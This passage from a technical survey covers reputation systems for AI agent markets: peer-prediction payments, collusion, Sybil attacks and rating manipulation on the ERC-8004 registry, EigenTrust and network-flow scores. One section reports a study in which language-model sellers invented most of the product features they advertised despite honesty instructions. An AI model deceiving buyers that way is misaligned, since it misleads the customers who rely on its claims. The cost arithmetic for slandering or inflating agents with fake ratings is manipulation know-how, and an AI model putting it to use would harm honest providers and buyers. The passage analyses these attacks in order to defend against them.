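Jurca and Faltings prove that paying for matching reports supports honesty if a provider is more likely than not to repeat its last action, whether good or bad. Agent B doesn't meet this condition, since it succeeds in 80% of its jobs regardless of what happened before. A witness that knows this, and expects others to be honest, is paid 68% of the time for honest reports and 80% of the time for always saying "good". Paying for matches would deter L's slander, but it would also hide the failures of B and of a provider that succeeds only 60% of the time, so A might hire the worse provider by mistake.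 Jurca and Faltings show that no payment rule can fix this once witnesses know a provider's fixed success rate.

In a simulation, 5,000 agents played about 1,000 rounds each of a game in which either side could cheat. The agents' behaviour met the condition. The reputation service prevented about 40% of the interactions in which someone would have cheated. In another run, 10% of the agents always lied and another 10% lied half the time. Both groups ran out of the currency used to buy reputation information and lost access to the service. But agents could not exchange this currency for their winnings in the game. An insider that lies only about B might keep enough of it to go on using the service, and would not mind losing a little if the slander brought in real business.

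### Accomplices and private beliefs

Jurca and Faltings calculate that matching favours honest reports over false ones as long as fewer than half the reports are false. This assumes that liars report the opposite of what they saw. An accomplice that always says "bad" does more harm, because L knows it will agree. The table shows how much the centre must pay for agreement to keep L honest, if each liar gains $10 from its lie and the centre picks the reference witness at random.

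| Liars among the witnesses | Each witness saw one job | Each witness saw ten jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | $27.78 | $10.41 |
| 2 of 5 | $500 | $21 |
| 3 of 6 | Lying pays more at any price | $57 |

An honest witness that has seen one good job also earns more by saying "bad" if it expects more than 26% of the others to say "bad" regardless of what they saw.

The scheme can also fail without conspiracy if a witness holds beliefs the centre doesn't know about. Suppose a witness is 90% sure that B is good and then sees a bad job. It still thinks another witness is 62% likely to have seen a good one. Under the quadratic rule, it expects to earn 0.35 for telling the truth and 0.52 for saying "good". Miller and colleagues recommend asking witnesses for their prior beliefs, preferably before they deal with the provider.

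Prelec's *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004) removes the incentive to agree with the consensus by rewarding answers that are more common than respondents collectively predicted. Truthful answers then maximise the expected score even for someone who expects to be in the minority. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models, proves that honesty can be an approximate equilibrium without shared beliefs. The proof requires a large pool of participants whose beliefs come from the same distribution, so it does not cover an agent with only four witnesses.

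### Cheaper payments and payments that resist collusion

Scoring rules usually pay more than is needed to keep honesty an equilibrium. Jurca and Faltings's 2006 paper finds the lowest payments that do so, using linear programming, a standard method for minimising a cost under constraints. In its example, a plumber's client could gain up to 6% of the price by lying. The cheapest scheme pays an honest client 7% of the price on average, while scoring rules pay 17% to 22%. Comparing each report with three others lowers the cost to 5.2%.

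Adding a filter to the original scheme lowers it to 2%. The filter holds each report until later ones arrive, and may drop it if it matches them poorly and the witness could have gained much by lying. The filter drops at most 2% of the useful reports.

None of this removes the uninformative equilibria. *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) gives a similar plumber example, in which a client gets $1.54 for matching another's positive report and $2.62 for matching a negative one. An honest client expects $1.34 or $1.60, depending on what it saw, so clients do better if they all complain every time and get $2.62 each. Every payment scheme for good-or-bad ratings that uses only one reference report has this flaw.

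With several reference reports, the centre can avoid paying witnesses that all say the same thing. For A's four witnesses, it could pay for "good" only if exactly two of the other three say "good", and for "bad" only if exactly one of them says "good". With one job each and a $10 outside gain, the payment would be $57.87. An honest witness would still expect to earn $18.89, but witnesses that all said "good" would earn nothing. Adding a small payment for a lone dissenter would give each of them a reason to say something different.

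But witnesses can still agree on different roles. If three always say "good" and one always says "bad", the three earn $57.87 each and the fourth gets only the token. Jurca and Faltings prove that no scheme can rule out every such arrangement. The fourth witness has little reason to join unless the others share their earnings or one party controls all four identities. Together the four would collect about $174, compared with $76 for honest reports. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) also concludes that payments can rule out lying when all witnesses follow the same fixed rule, but not when they coordinate on different roles.

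If the witnesses outside the coalition are honest, payments can make honesty each colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders do, but not if more than half the witnesses collude. In 5,000 randomly generated settings, the cost of the payments rose exponentially once the coalition exceeded about a third of the witnesses. If one party controls many identities, payments can often make its combined reports accurate even if only one other witness is honest, though at a higher cost. No scheme gives a strict incentive for honesty if witnesses can learn one another's reports before filing their own.

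These results also assume that every identity has dealt with the provider. Jurca and Faltings suggest tying each report to a real transaction, as a travel site can with hotel bookings. Without such proof, a witness could collect payments for jobs that never took place. ERC-8004, a public reputation registry for AI agents, does not require this proof.

### Comparing witnesses over several providers

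Another way to make empty agreement unprofitable is to compare two witnesses' reports over several tasks, such as judging several providers. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) defines *informed truthfulness* to mean that a pair of honest witnesses earns strictly more than any pair in which at least one ignores what it saw. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) explains that a stronger guarantee comes from paying witnesses according to how much information their reports carry about each other. Distorting a report cannot add information, so a witness earns the most by being honest, whatever the other witness does.

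*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) achieves this with two witnesses and, for good-or-bad ratings, only four tasks. The centre needs no prior knowledge of the providers. It splits the tasks into two halves and computes, for each half,

$$D = n_{gg}\,n_{bb} - n_{gb}\,n_{bg}$$

where $n_{gg}$ counts the tasks that both witnesses call good, $n_{gb}$ those that only the first calls good, and so on. The payment is proportional to the product of the two values of *D*. A witness that always says "good" makes both values zero and earns nothing.

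Suppose W1 and L rate four providers, split into two halves with one good provider and one bad one in each. If both witnesses are honest, *D* is 1 in each half, and so is the product. If L slanders only B, *D* is zero in B's half, so the product is zero and L loses the whole payment. A witness that inverts every report earns as much as an honest one, because the two negative values of *D* multiply to a positive number.

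The guarantee applies only to witnesses that follow the same rule for every task, whereas L singles out B. It also accounts only for the scheme's own payments, so the centre would still have to pay L enough to outweigh whatever it gains elsewhere.

### Language-model sellers that lose sales by lying

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested a related idea on language-model agents acting as sellers rather than witnesses. The agents write product listings and can invent features to win sales. Under competitive pressure, four models released in 2024 and 2025 made up 63% to 80% of the features they added, even when told to be honest.

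The platform cannot check the products and sees only complaints. It lowers a seller's reputation, and hence its sales, by

$$P = c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\, D-\tau)$$

Here *D* is the complaint rate, *r* is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* is the overall severity of the penalty. The threshold τ, about 7.5%, allows for the complaints that honest sellers receive by mistake. The factor with λ makes penalties harsher for trusted sellers, because customers question their claims less.

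In simulated markets with 30 sellers, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under the beta reputation system and 91% under a flat penalty. The rule also gave the best overall result for consumers and honest sellers of all the policies tested.

The penalty alone hardly changed what the models wrote. They became more honest when each fall in their score also came with a note telling them to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider what might have hurt them. When the note stayed in memory, the share of invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, and by 17 and 34 for the two closed ones.

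Yang and colleagues did not test colluding sellers. The buyers in their simulation sometimes complain by mistake, but never to harm a competitor. If L filed enough false complaints to exceed the threshold, an honest seller would lose reputation just as a dishonest one does, and the rule would not penalise L.

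## ERC-8004: a public reputation registry for AI agents

Researchers tested most of the models so far in simulated markets, but ERC-8004 is in public use. It is a proposed standard for Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly and from which nobody can delete an entry. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025 so that agents with different owners could find and judge one another without a central operator. The system went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and a few days later on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. AI agents collected more than 150,000 ratings on it in its first three and a half months.

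### Three registries and one rule

The standard describes three programs that run on the blockchain. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The Reputation Registry stores ratings. The Validation Registry is for the results of independent checks, such as another party rerunning a job, but it was not yet operating on any of the three chains in May 2026.

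A rating is a number with up to two free-text labels for what it measures, such as "uptime". It can link to a file with more detail, including proof that the witness paid for a job. A witness can revoke its rating, which marks the entry without erasing it. An early snapshot, *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), contains 980 ratings from 197 addresses and no revocations.

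The Reputation Registry prevents an agent's owner or authorised operator from rating that agent. Anyone else can rate it without registering, paying a deposit or ever having dealt with it.

Earlier versions were stricter. In the first draft, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could rate it. A later draft on Ethereum's website still required a signed permission and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but the live version does neither. The permission would have kept L from rating B without working with it first. But a bad provider could have refused permission to unhappy customers and granted it to invented ones, and Sybil attacks were still possible, according to the later draft.

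The registry doesn't compute an official score. A program can request an agent's average rating, but it must list the witnesses to include, and it can also filter by label. The designers expected other services to emerge that would rate the witnesses. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first study of the system across several chains, reports that these witness ratings do not yet exist. Until they do, agent A has to decide which witnesses to believe before it requests a rating, even when it is new and knows none of them.

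### How to move an average

If A simply averages every rating, one liar can set the result. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, so they sum to *nm*. One more rating *v* makes the mean (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1). Setting this equal to a target τ and solving for *v* gives

$$v = (n+1)\,\tau - n\,m$$

Suppose W1, W2 and W3 rate B at 80, 70 and 90, the success rates they saw, for a mean of 80. To pull the mean down to 65, L must submit 4 × 65 − 3 × 80 = 20, the same false rate it reported in the original example. But the registry accepts any number between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸, so L could submit −240 and bring the mean to 0. A long record does not prevent this, because the rating L needs grows only in proportion to the number of existing ratings. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce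 that mean to 0.

A can stop this by treating every value above 100 as 100 and every value below 0 as 0. The attacker then needs several ratings. If it adds *k* ratings at the maximum, $v_{max}$, the mean becomes (*nm* + *k*$v_{max}$)/(*n* + *k*), which reaches τ when

$$k \ge n\,\frac{\tau - m}{v_{max} - \tau}$$

An agent with four ratings averaging 70 needs eight ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, while an agent whose only rating is 80 needs one.

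The same reasoning applies to slander. Adding *k* ratings of 0 brings the mean down to τ when *k* is at least *n*(*m* − τ)/τ. If B has 30 honest ratings averaging 80, five zeros put it below A's bar of 70, whereas an accomplice would need 30 perfect ratings to raise it to 90. When users demand high scores, pulling an agent down therefore takes far fewer ratings than pushing one up.

Xiong and colleagues applied the second formula to ratings that appeared to use a scale from 0 to 100. On every chain, the median agent needed one perfect rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. This is partly because rated agents have few ratings, averaging 2.0 on Ethereum and 4.3 on Base.

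A rating costs only the blockchain's transaction fee. The median fee, which is also the median cost of moving an agent to 90, was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. The five ratings of zero against B would cost a little over one cent on Base.

Xiong and colleagues compare the Base figure with the $0.70 that the median paid agent had received there, which is 259 times as much. The comparison is loose because an attacker does not collect everything its target has earned, and because the $0.70 leaves out payments the researchers could not assign to a single agent. The low median also suggests that very little money has depended on these scores so far.

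An average can mislead even when nobody lies, because ratings use different units. Some witnesses record a 1 to mean that an agent is reachable. If a monitoring service truthfully gives B a 1, B's average falls from 80 to 60.25 and A turns B down. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were revenue figures. Filtering by label does not always solve this, since ratings labelled "review" on Ethereum mix five-point and hundred-point scales.

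### What the registries contained in May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three chains from launch to May 13, 2026, along with the linked files, the fees, and payments to agents.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
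| Witnesses | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Witnesses flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged witnesses | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered agents were placeholders. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate count by OB-David, found that about 95% of the agents on Ethereum had no clients by June 9. Nearly all the ratings came from ordinary wallets, and registered agents rarely rated one another. But a program can also use an ordinary wallet, so this does not show how many of the raters were people.

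Almost no rating came with evidence that the witness had dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of witnesses on Base had ever made the kind of payment used by x402, a protocol for paying over the web. The other 93.8% may still have used the agents they rated, because a service can be free, and a customer can pay in another currency or from another wallet.

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by tracing each witness to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. This works because a new wallet normally needs some of the chain's currency to pay fees, and the blockchain shows who sent it first. They grouped witnesses with a common origin, including witnesses on different chains, and flagged them as Sybils. They left out funders that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), since these may be shared infrastructure.

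On BSC and Base, most rated agents had only flagged ratings. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ones had lowered the median agent's score by 9 points on BSC and raised it by 11 points on Ethereum. Agents with a working service had the most to gain, and flagged witnesses had rated 81% of them, compared with 26% of all rated agents.

### What a shared funder proves

Common funding is a reason to suspect that several wallets have one owner, but unrelated people can share a funder too. For example, a cryptocurrency exchange may send money to thousands of customers from the same wallet. Two honest witnesses who bought their currency there would share a funder, and the rule as Xiong and colleagues state it excludes only smart contracts.

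Of the 770 ratings on Base that claimed proof of payment, 92.6% came from flagged witnesses, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed proof is worthless as a sign of honesty. But 668 of the 770, including at least 611 of the flagged ones, cite a real payment into the escrow account of a single marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol. A Sybil operator may have paid itself for fake jobs or copied payment codes from the public record. Alternatively, the marketplace or a service connected with it may have funded its customers' wallets, in which case the witnesses may be genuine. The funding trace does not distinguish between these explanations.

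The behaviour of some groups is much stronger evidence. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. On BSC, one funder financed 20 witnesses that produced 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all those on the chain, including 6,295 in their busiest 24 hours. The group gave a score of exactly 70 in 73% of its ratings, which suggests a script and may explain why flagged ratings lowered scores on BSC. The group does not seem to have been trying to slander particular rivals.

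On Base, 41% of rated agents had no link to a file describing what they do. It is hard to see what job a witness could have given these agents, regardless of who paid the witness's fees.

The test will also miss some liars. Someone who funds each wallet through a different exchange leaves no common origin, so the flagged share could be too low as well as too high. The figures are best read as a measure of coordination, because an automated service that checks whether agents are online would look much like a Sybil group even if all its reports were true. If such a service used 20 wallets, A should still not count them as 20 independent witnesses. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether anyone lost money by relying on a manipulated score.

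### Starting over, or buying a good name

Cheap identities also protect a provider that has cheated. An agent on ERC-8004 cannot delete its bad ratings, but its owner can abandon it and register a new one for the price of a transaction. Bad ratings deter cheating less when an identity is easy to replace. Economists have studied this problem, called whitewashing, at least since Friedman and Resnick's 2001 paper on the social cost of cheap pseudonyms.

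If agents can freely start over under new identities, none has a reason to keep a reputation worse than a newcomer's. The only way to deter misconduct is then to treat newcomers badly, which also hurts the honest ones. TRAVOS and Yu and Singh's model made opposite choices about how to treat unknown witnesses. On ERC-8004, L can use a new wallet for every lie, so A would gain nothing by learning to ignore the old ones.

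An agent can leave its ratings behind without changing its name by moving to another chain, because each chain has its own registry. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, and the agents' scores on the two chains were uncorrelated.

A cheat can also buy a good reputation. An agent's identity on ERC-8004 is a token that its owner can sell, and the ratings stay attached to it. The buyer might replace the agent's software the same day. One participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum objected early on that ratings do not guarantee an agent will perform the same way after a sale.

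A could watch the registry for changes of owner, but that would not be enough under *ERC-8217*, a draft Ethereum extension that binds an agent to another token, such as a collectible character. Whoever buys that token controls the agent, but the owner listed in ERC-8004 stays the same, so A would also have to check who holds the other token.

### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, work out when a provider that can replace its identity will cheat. Their provider handles a volume of business *v*, which grows with its score and the length of its record. If it is honest, it earns a fee *f* on each unit of volume. If it cheats, it takes a share θ of the current volume, pays a fixed cost κ to re-enter the market, and starts again with a low volume $v_0$. It values income one period later at β times the same income now.

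The comparison is simplest when reputations change so slowly that volume is almost constant. An honest provider then earns *fv* in every period, which is worth *fv*/(1 − β) in total. Cheating is better if

$$\theta v - \kappa + \frac{\beta f v_0}{1-\beta} > \frac{f v}{1-\beta}$$

provided the newcomer then finds it best to stay honest. With values that Gatta and colleagues use (θ = 0.7, *f* = 0.06, κ = 0.05, $v_0$ = 0.01 and β = 0.9), honesty is worth 0.6*v* and cheating is worth about 0.7*v* − 0.045. The provider is honest until its volume passes 0.45, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, and then it cheats. A better reputation makes this provider less trustworthy, because it has more of its customers' money to take.

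If the provider is more patient, with β = 0.95, honesty is worth 1.2*v* and it never cheats. In this simplified case, reputation deters cheating when *f*/(1 − β) is greater than θ, meaning that the provider's expected fees exceed what it could take at once. The simplification becomes inaccurate when reputations change quickly, and Gatta and colleagues solve the full model numerically for those cases.

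Cheating can be even more tempting when a provider can keep its damaged identity than when it must start over, because the old identity retains part of its long record. Forcing cheats to start over therefore deters them more, as long as newcomers get little business. If a newcomer can buy dozens of perfect ratings for a few cents, $v_0$ is larger and so is the gain from cheating.

Gatta and colleagues also consider a stake that the provider loses if it cheats. In the example with β = 0.9, if locking up the stake costs 3% of its value per period, a stake of about 8% of volume is enough to keep the provider honest. The stake also makes business less profitable, which reduces the effort an honest provider puts into its work. The model assumes that someone can tell when a provider has cheated, and its parameter values are illustrative, not estimates from real markets. Gatta and colleagues leave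 witnesses who lie strategically to future research.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and recommended six changes, none of which they tested. One is a shared test of whether an agent is active, so that placeholders do not appear in searches or collect reputations. Another is a fixed unit and range for each label, which would prevent an honest score of 1 from being misread on a different scale.

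They also recommend replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean and limiting how much one witness can contribute. On Base, one witness had rated the same agent 1,181 times. The median of 80, 70, 90 and 20 is 75, so A would hire B despite L's report. If L adds a second rating of 20 from another wallet, the median falls to 70 and A rejects B. False ratings, however extreme, can't move the median outside the range of the honest ones until they make up about half of the total, but a liar can easily reach that share by creating new wallets.

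Two other recommendations are meant to make false ratings more expensive. The registry could require proof of a payment or completed task, and it could weight a witness by the amount it has paid or make it risk a deposit. L would then have to hire B before slandering it, but this may be worth the money if L wants B's customers and B's jobs are cheap. A dishonest provider could also pay itself through a second wallet in order to rate itself, losing only the fees and any marketplace commission.

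The last recommendation is to group witnesses by funder or by verified identity, limit each group's influence, and extend the ban on self-rating to wallets that share the owner's funder. This would have caught the 80 wallets on Base if the filter had looked behind smart contracts. It would also suppress ratings from many customers of the same exchange, and attackers who know the rule can fund their wallets separately.

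One developer in the *ERC-8004* forum thread objected that an agent can create fake clients to praise itself, then described a system called AgentBond, in which providers too put up money before accepting work and lose it if they fail. Two out of three reviewers decide any dispute, so A must then rely on the reviewers to be honest. *ERC-8259*, a separate draft for an agent registry, suggests collateral at registration, which would make whitewashing and Sybil attacks more expensive but would also keep out honest newcomers with little money.

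*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* addresses agents that escape a penalty by changing chains. It links an agent's registrations on several chains to one account. Penalties stay with the account even if its owner removes the link to the chain where the misconduct happened, while good ratings count only as long as the link exists. An owner therefore cannot drop only the penalties, but could still start over by opening a new account and registering new agents.

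The rule on who may rate does not appear to have changed since the study's data ended in May. In late June, the *ERC-8004* discussion was mostly about validation, including how to state exactly what a check has proved and how several validators could combine their results. In October, *AgentValve* (2026) still described ERC-8004 as a proposed standard and repeated Xiong and colleagues' figures. It warned that a buyer who turns a reputation score directly into a payment can put any amount at risk. It proposed limiting payments through a network of trust relationships, in which an attacker cannot gain capacity by adding fake identities.

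## EigenTrust and network flow: reputation that fake identities cannot inflate

A few new wallets can shift an average rating on ERC-8004 because the average counts a stranger's rating as much as an old customer's. Other methods give weight only to identities that someone trustworthy has dealt with. Trust then spreads from agent to agent, and a group of fake identities has only the trust that real agents have passed to it. Yu and Singh's method also passes referrals from agent to agent, but only to find witnesses, and it gives each new witness full weight at first.

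### How EigenTrust spreads trust

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes how to compute one score per peer across a whole file-sharing network where malicious peers hand out fake files. The basic method has three steps.

1. Each peer *i* takes the good downloads it has had from peer *j* and subtracts the bad ones. The result is $s_{ij}$.
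2. It replaces negative results with zero and divides by the total, so that the trust it hands out adds up to 1:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_j \max(s_{ij},0)}$$

3. All peers start with equal scores. In each round, every peer passes its whole score on to the others in these proportions, until the scores stop changing:

$$t_j^{(k+1)} = \sum_i c_{ij}\, t_i^{(k)}$$

EigenTrust weights each peer's opinion by that peer's own trust score. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

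The method works for jobs as well as files. Suppose there are three witnesses, W1, W2 and W3, and a fourth agent, B. W1 has seen B do eight good jobs and two bad ones, so it rates B at 8 − 2 = 6. If W1 rates the other two witnesses at 3 each, it gives half its trust to B and a quarter to each of them. Suppose W2 and W3 also give half their trust to B and a quarter to each of the other witnesses, while B divides its trust equally among all three. If every agent starts with a score of 0.25, B's score goes to 0.375, then 0.313, then 0.344, and settles at 0.333, while each witness ends at 0.222.

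Dividing by the total makes inflated counts useless, since L has one unit of trust to hand out whether it claims ten jobs or a thousand. Replacing negative scores with 0 also weakens slander. L's report of (2, 8) on B comes to −6 and is counted as 0, as if L had never dealt with B, so L can hurt B only by giving its trust to B's rivals.

But the division also discards information. The scores are only relative, so A cannot compare B's 0.333 with its own threshold of 0.7. Subtracting bad jobs from good ones also favours busy providers, because 600 good jobs and 400 bad ones score 200, while ten good jobs and no bad ones score 10.

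### A ring of colluders

Now suppose L has two accomplices. L gives all its trust to the first, which gives all its trust to the second, which gives all its trust back to L. The ring needs trust from one honest agent, so L does a few good jobs for W3, which then gives L a fifth of its trust. In every round, some of W3's trust enters the ring and none comes out. The ring eventually holds all the trust in the network.

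Kamvar and colleagues prevent this with pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers or first users. In each round, the system sets aside a fixed share *a* of all trust and gives it to them:

$$t_j^{(k+1)} = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\, t_i^{(k)} + a\,p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the pre-trusted peer's portion, which is zero for everyone else. The table shows the final scores when *a* is 0.2 and W1 is the only pre-trusted peer.

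| | Four agents, no ring | Ring, nobody pre-trusted | Ring, W1 pre-trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.32 |
| W2 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.15 |
| W3 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.33 | 0 | 0.24 |
| L and its accomplices together | – | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The ring's total depends only on how much trust W3 passes to it, so a ring of 300 members would also hold 0.13. Fake identities can still raise L's own score within that total. L would score 0.03 if it acted alone and gave out no trust. Adding one fake partner that exchanges praise with L raises its score to 0.07, because trust entering the pair goes back and forth before it leaves. Pre-trusted peers limit the damage from fake identities, but L still gains by creating them. This example supports Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, which disputes the claim that EigenTrust resists Sybils and collusion.

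The pre-trusted peers also have great power. If L were a second pre-trusted peer alongside W1, the ring would hold 0.56 of all trust. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that pre-trusted peers must not belong to a malicious group. They suggest choosing very few, but leave how to choose them to others.

### What the EigenTrust simulations found

The simulated network had 60 ordinary good peers, three pre-trusted peers and a varying number of malicious peers. The malicious ones connected to the busiest peers. With colluders making up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were fake when peers chose sources at random, compared with about 10% when they used EigenTrust. Half of that 10% came from good peers, which sent out a bad file by mistake 5% of the time. EigenTrust still worked when colluders made up 70% of the network.

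Those tests assumed that the network computed the scores correctly. In practice, several peers compute each score and settle differences by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a group with more than 40% of the network could influence that vote.

Malicious peers did more harm by camouflaging themselves with genuine files than by colluding openly. In a network with 53 good peers and 20 malicious ones, they did the most harm when half their files were genuine. At that point, 28% of downloads were fake. To get chosen, though, the malicious peers had to put effort into serving real files.

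Some malicious peers acted as spies: they served only genuine files, earned trust for doing so, and gave all of it to accomplices that served only fakes. With spies, 400 genuine uploads led to 5,000 fake downloads, whereas camouflage needed more than 1,000 genuine uploads for the same result. Like the beta system's discounting, EigenTrust judges a peer's opinions by the service it provides, so its scores do not reveal which peers are spies.

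Newcomers were another weak point. A new peer has a score of zero, so the system sends 10% of downloads to peers with no score to give them a chance. An attacker can fill that pool with thousands of identities and replace each one after a single fake upload, so that honest newcomers are almost never chosen. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new identity solve a puzzle that only a human can solve, but that would not work well in a market of software agents.

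### Why a score that treats everyone alike fails

EigenTrust without pre-trusted peers is a symmetric score, meaning it depends only on who has rated whom and not on who the agents are. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric score can be Sybil-proof.

The proof relies on an attacker being able to copy the whole network. Suppose B outranks L. L creates a fake twin for every agent and has the twins rate one another exactly as the real agents have. Because the two networks are identical, a symmetric score must give B's twin the same score as B. L now owns an identity that ranks as high as B without having served anyone.

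To tell the two networks apart, a score needs a reference point that an attacker cannot copy, which can be a set of pre-trusted peers or the asking agent itself. Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016) give PageRank, the web-search method that resembles EigenTrust, as an example of a symmetric score and maximum flow as an example of an asymmetric one.

### Measuring flow from the asking agent

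A flow score treats the network as a system of pipes. Each agent's satisfactory past trade with another sets the width of the pipe between them, and the score is the maximum total flow from the asking agent to the rated agent across all routes.

Suppose A has done 10 units of good trade with W1 and 6 with W3, while W1 has done 8 with B and W3 has done 9 with B. Each route from A to B can carry only the smaller of its two amounts, so the route through W1 carries 8 and the route through W3 carries 6. B's score is their sum, 14.

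L's group has also won 1 unit of business from each of two honest agents, W1 and W3. Its members may record a million units of trade with one another, but everything that flows from A to any of them must pass through those two links. No member can therefore score above 2, no matter how many members there are.

L's slander does not lower B's score, because L cannot reduce the capacity of the links from W1 and W3 to B. W2's honest complaints would also leave the score at 14 if B started to cheat, unless the system subtracts trust after a fraud.

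### A limit on each fake, or on all of them?

The limit of 2 applies to each member of L's group separately. If the group has 100 members and A will do 2 units of work for anyone who scores 2, the group can collect 200 units.

*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in networks whose members do work for one another, such as sharing files. It compares an attack's profit, the total work that the fake identities can obtain, with its cost, the work that the attacker has done for others. An attack is *strongly beneficial* if it yields a profit at no cost, or if the ratio of profit to cost grows without limit as the attacker adds identities.

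Seuken and Parkes (2011) had claimed to prove that every reasonable scheme is open to such attacks. Stannat and colleagues found a gap in the proof, which left out the work the attacker did to gain a foothold, and Seuken and Parkes agreed. The conclusion still holds with one more condition, that adding another identity beside the first never lowers the first one's score. An attacker can then do one real job and have any number of fake identities claim to have worked for it. Each fake scores as much as the first identity, and the attacker does no more work. Maximum flow has this weakness.

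Stannat and colleagues then worked out conditions that together prevent strongly beneficial attacks, at least when benefit means reputation:

- An agent scores above zero only if a chain of work connects it to the asking agent.
- Trust passed along a chain never exceeds its weakest link.
- An extra chain to an agent adds no more than it would if it were the only one.
- Fakes that stand side by side share what a single fake would have had.
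- The scores in an ever-longer chain of fakes add up to a finite total.

Sharing also hurts honest agents, because newcomers who worked for the same partner must split a single allowance. Limiting scores does not always limit losses. Stannat and colleagues point out that personalised PageRank scores add up to no more than 1, yet an attacker with one fake partner can extract unlimited work. Even a finite ratio of work taken to work contributed may mean large losses for the victims, since that ratio could be a hundred to one.

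### Anduin: rating providers through shared customers

Two designs from 2026 apply network flow to markets where AI agents buy services. Both build on Bazaar, in which Post, Shah and Mislove computed flow over the successful trades of an online marketplace.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses only payments, not ratings. Its dataset contains 66.1 million payments made through x402 on 16 blockchains between March 23 and August 26, 2026. They totaled $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent.

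Suppose A wants to choose among providers it has never used. Anduin starts from the providers A already pays, finds their other customers, and then finds the other providers those customers pay. Each route from A to a new provider has three links, and the amount paid sets the capacity of each link.

Ramji and colleagues compared three ways of adding up the routes. Suppose A has paid $4 to a provider. Another customer has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to a new one, and a third customer has paid $1 to each.

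- Maximum flow gives the new provider 4, because A's own $4 limits everything.
- The summed rating lets each customer use A's $4 separately, which gives 4 + 1 = 5.
- The amplified rating pools those allowances, so the larger customer can use both, which gives 8.

To raise its own provider's rating, an attacker has to create fake customers that share a provider with A and pay that provider real money. If that provider is honest, the attacker never gets the money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker that spends *m* dollars this way cannot raise its provider's rating above *m* under any of the three rules, however many fake customers it creates.

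The test covered 813 buyers who tried an established provider for the first time in the 30 days after June 21. The table shows how often each rating ranked the provider the buyer chose first among several hundred candidates. It also shows how much an attacker would have to spend to put its own provider first, or in the top 25, for all 813 buyers.

| Rating | Chosen provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 25 |
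|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Shared customers' total spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Plain maximum flow is hard to manipulate but predicts badly, because A's spending caps every candidate's score and many candidates reach the cap, which produced ties for 78% of buyers. The amplified rating is nearly as accurate as counting shared customers and costs 23 times as much to manipulate.

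The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days, but an attacker can choose its victims. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and taking first place on that buyer's list would cost only $291, or 2.3% of that spending. The attack would be worthwhile for anyone who expected to gain more than $291 from that buyer.

The accuracy figures measure where buyers went next, not whether they got good service, and they cover only the 813 of 136,646 buyers who met the test's conditions. A buyer has no personal ratings until it makes its first payment. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list, which again gives power to whoever writes the list. A new provider stays unrated until it wins a shared customer.

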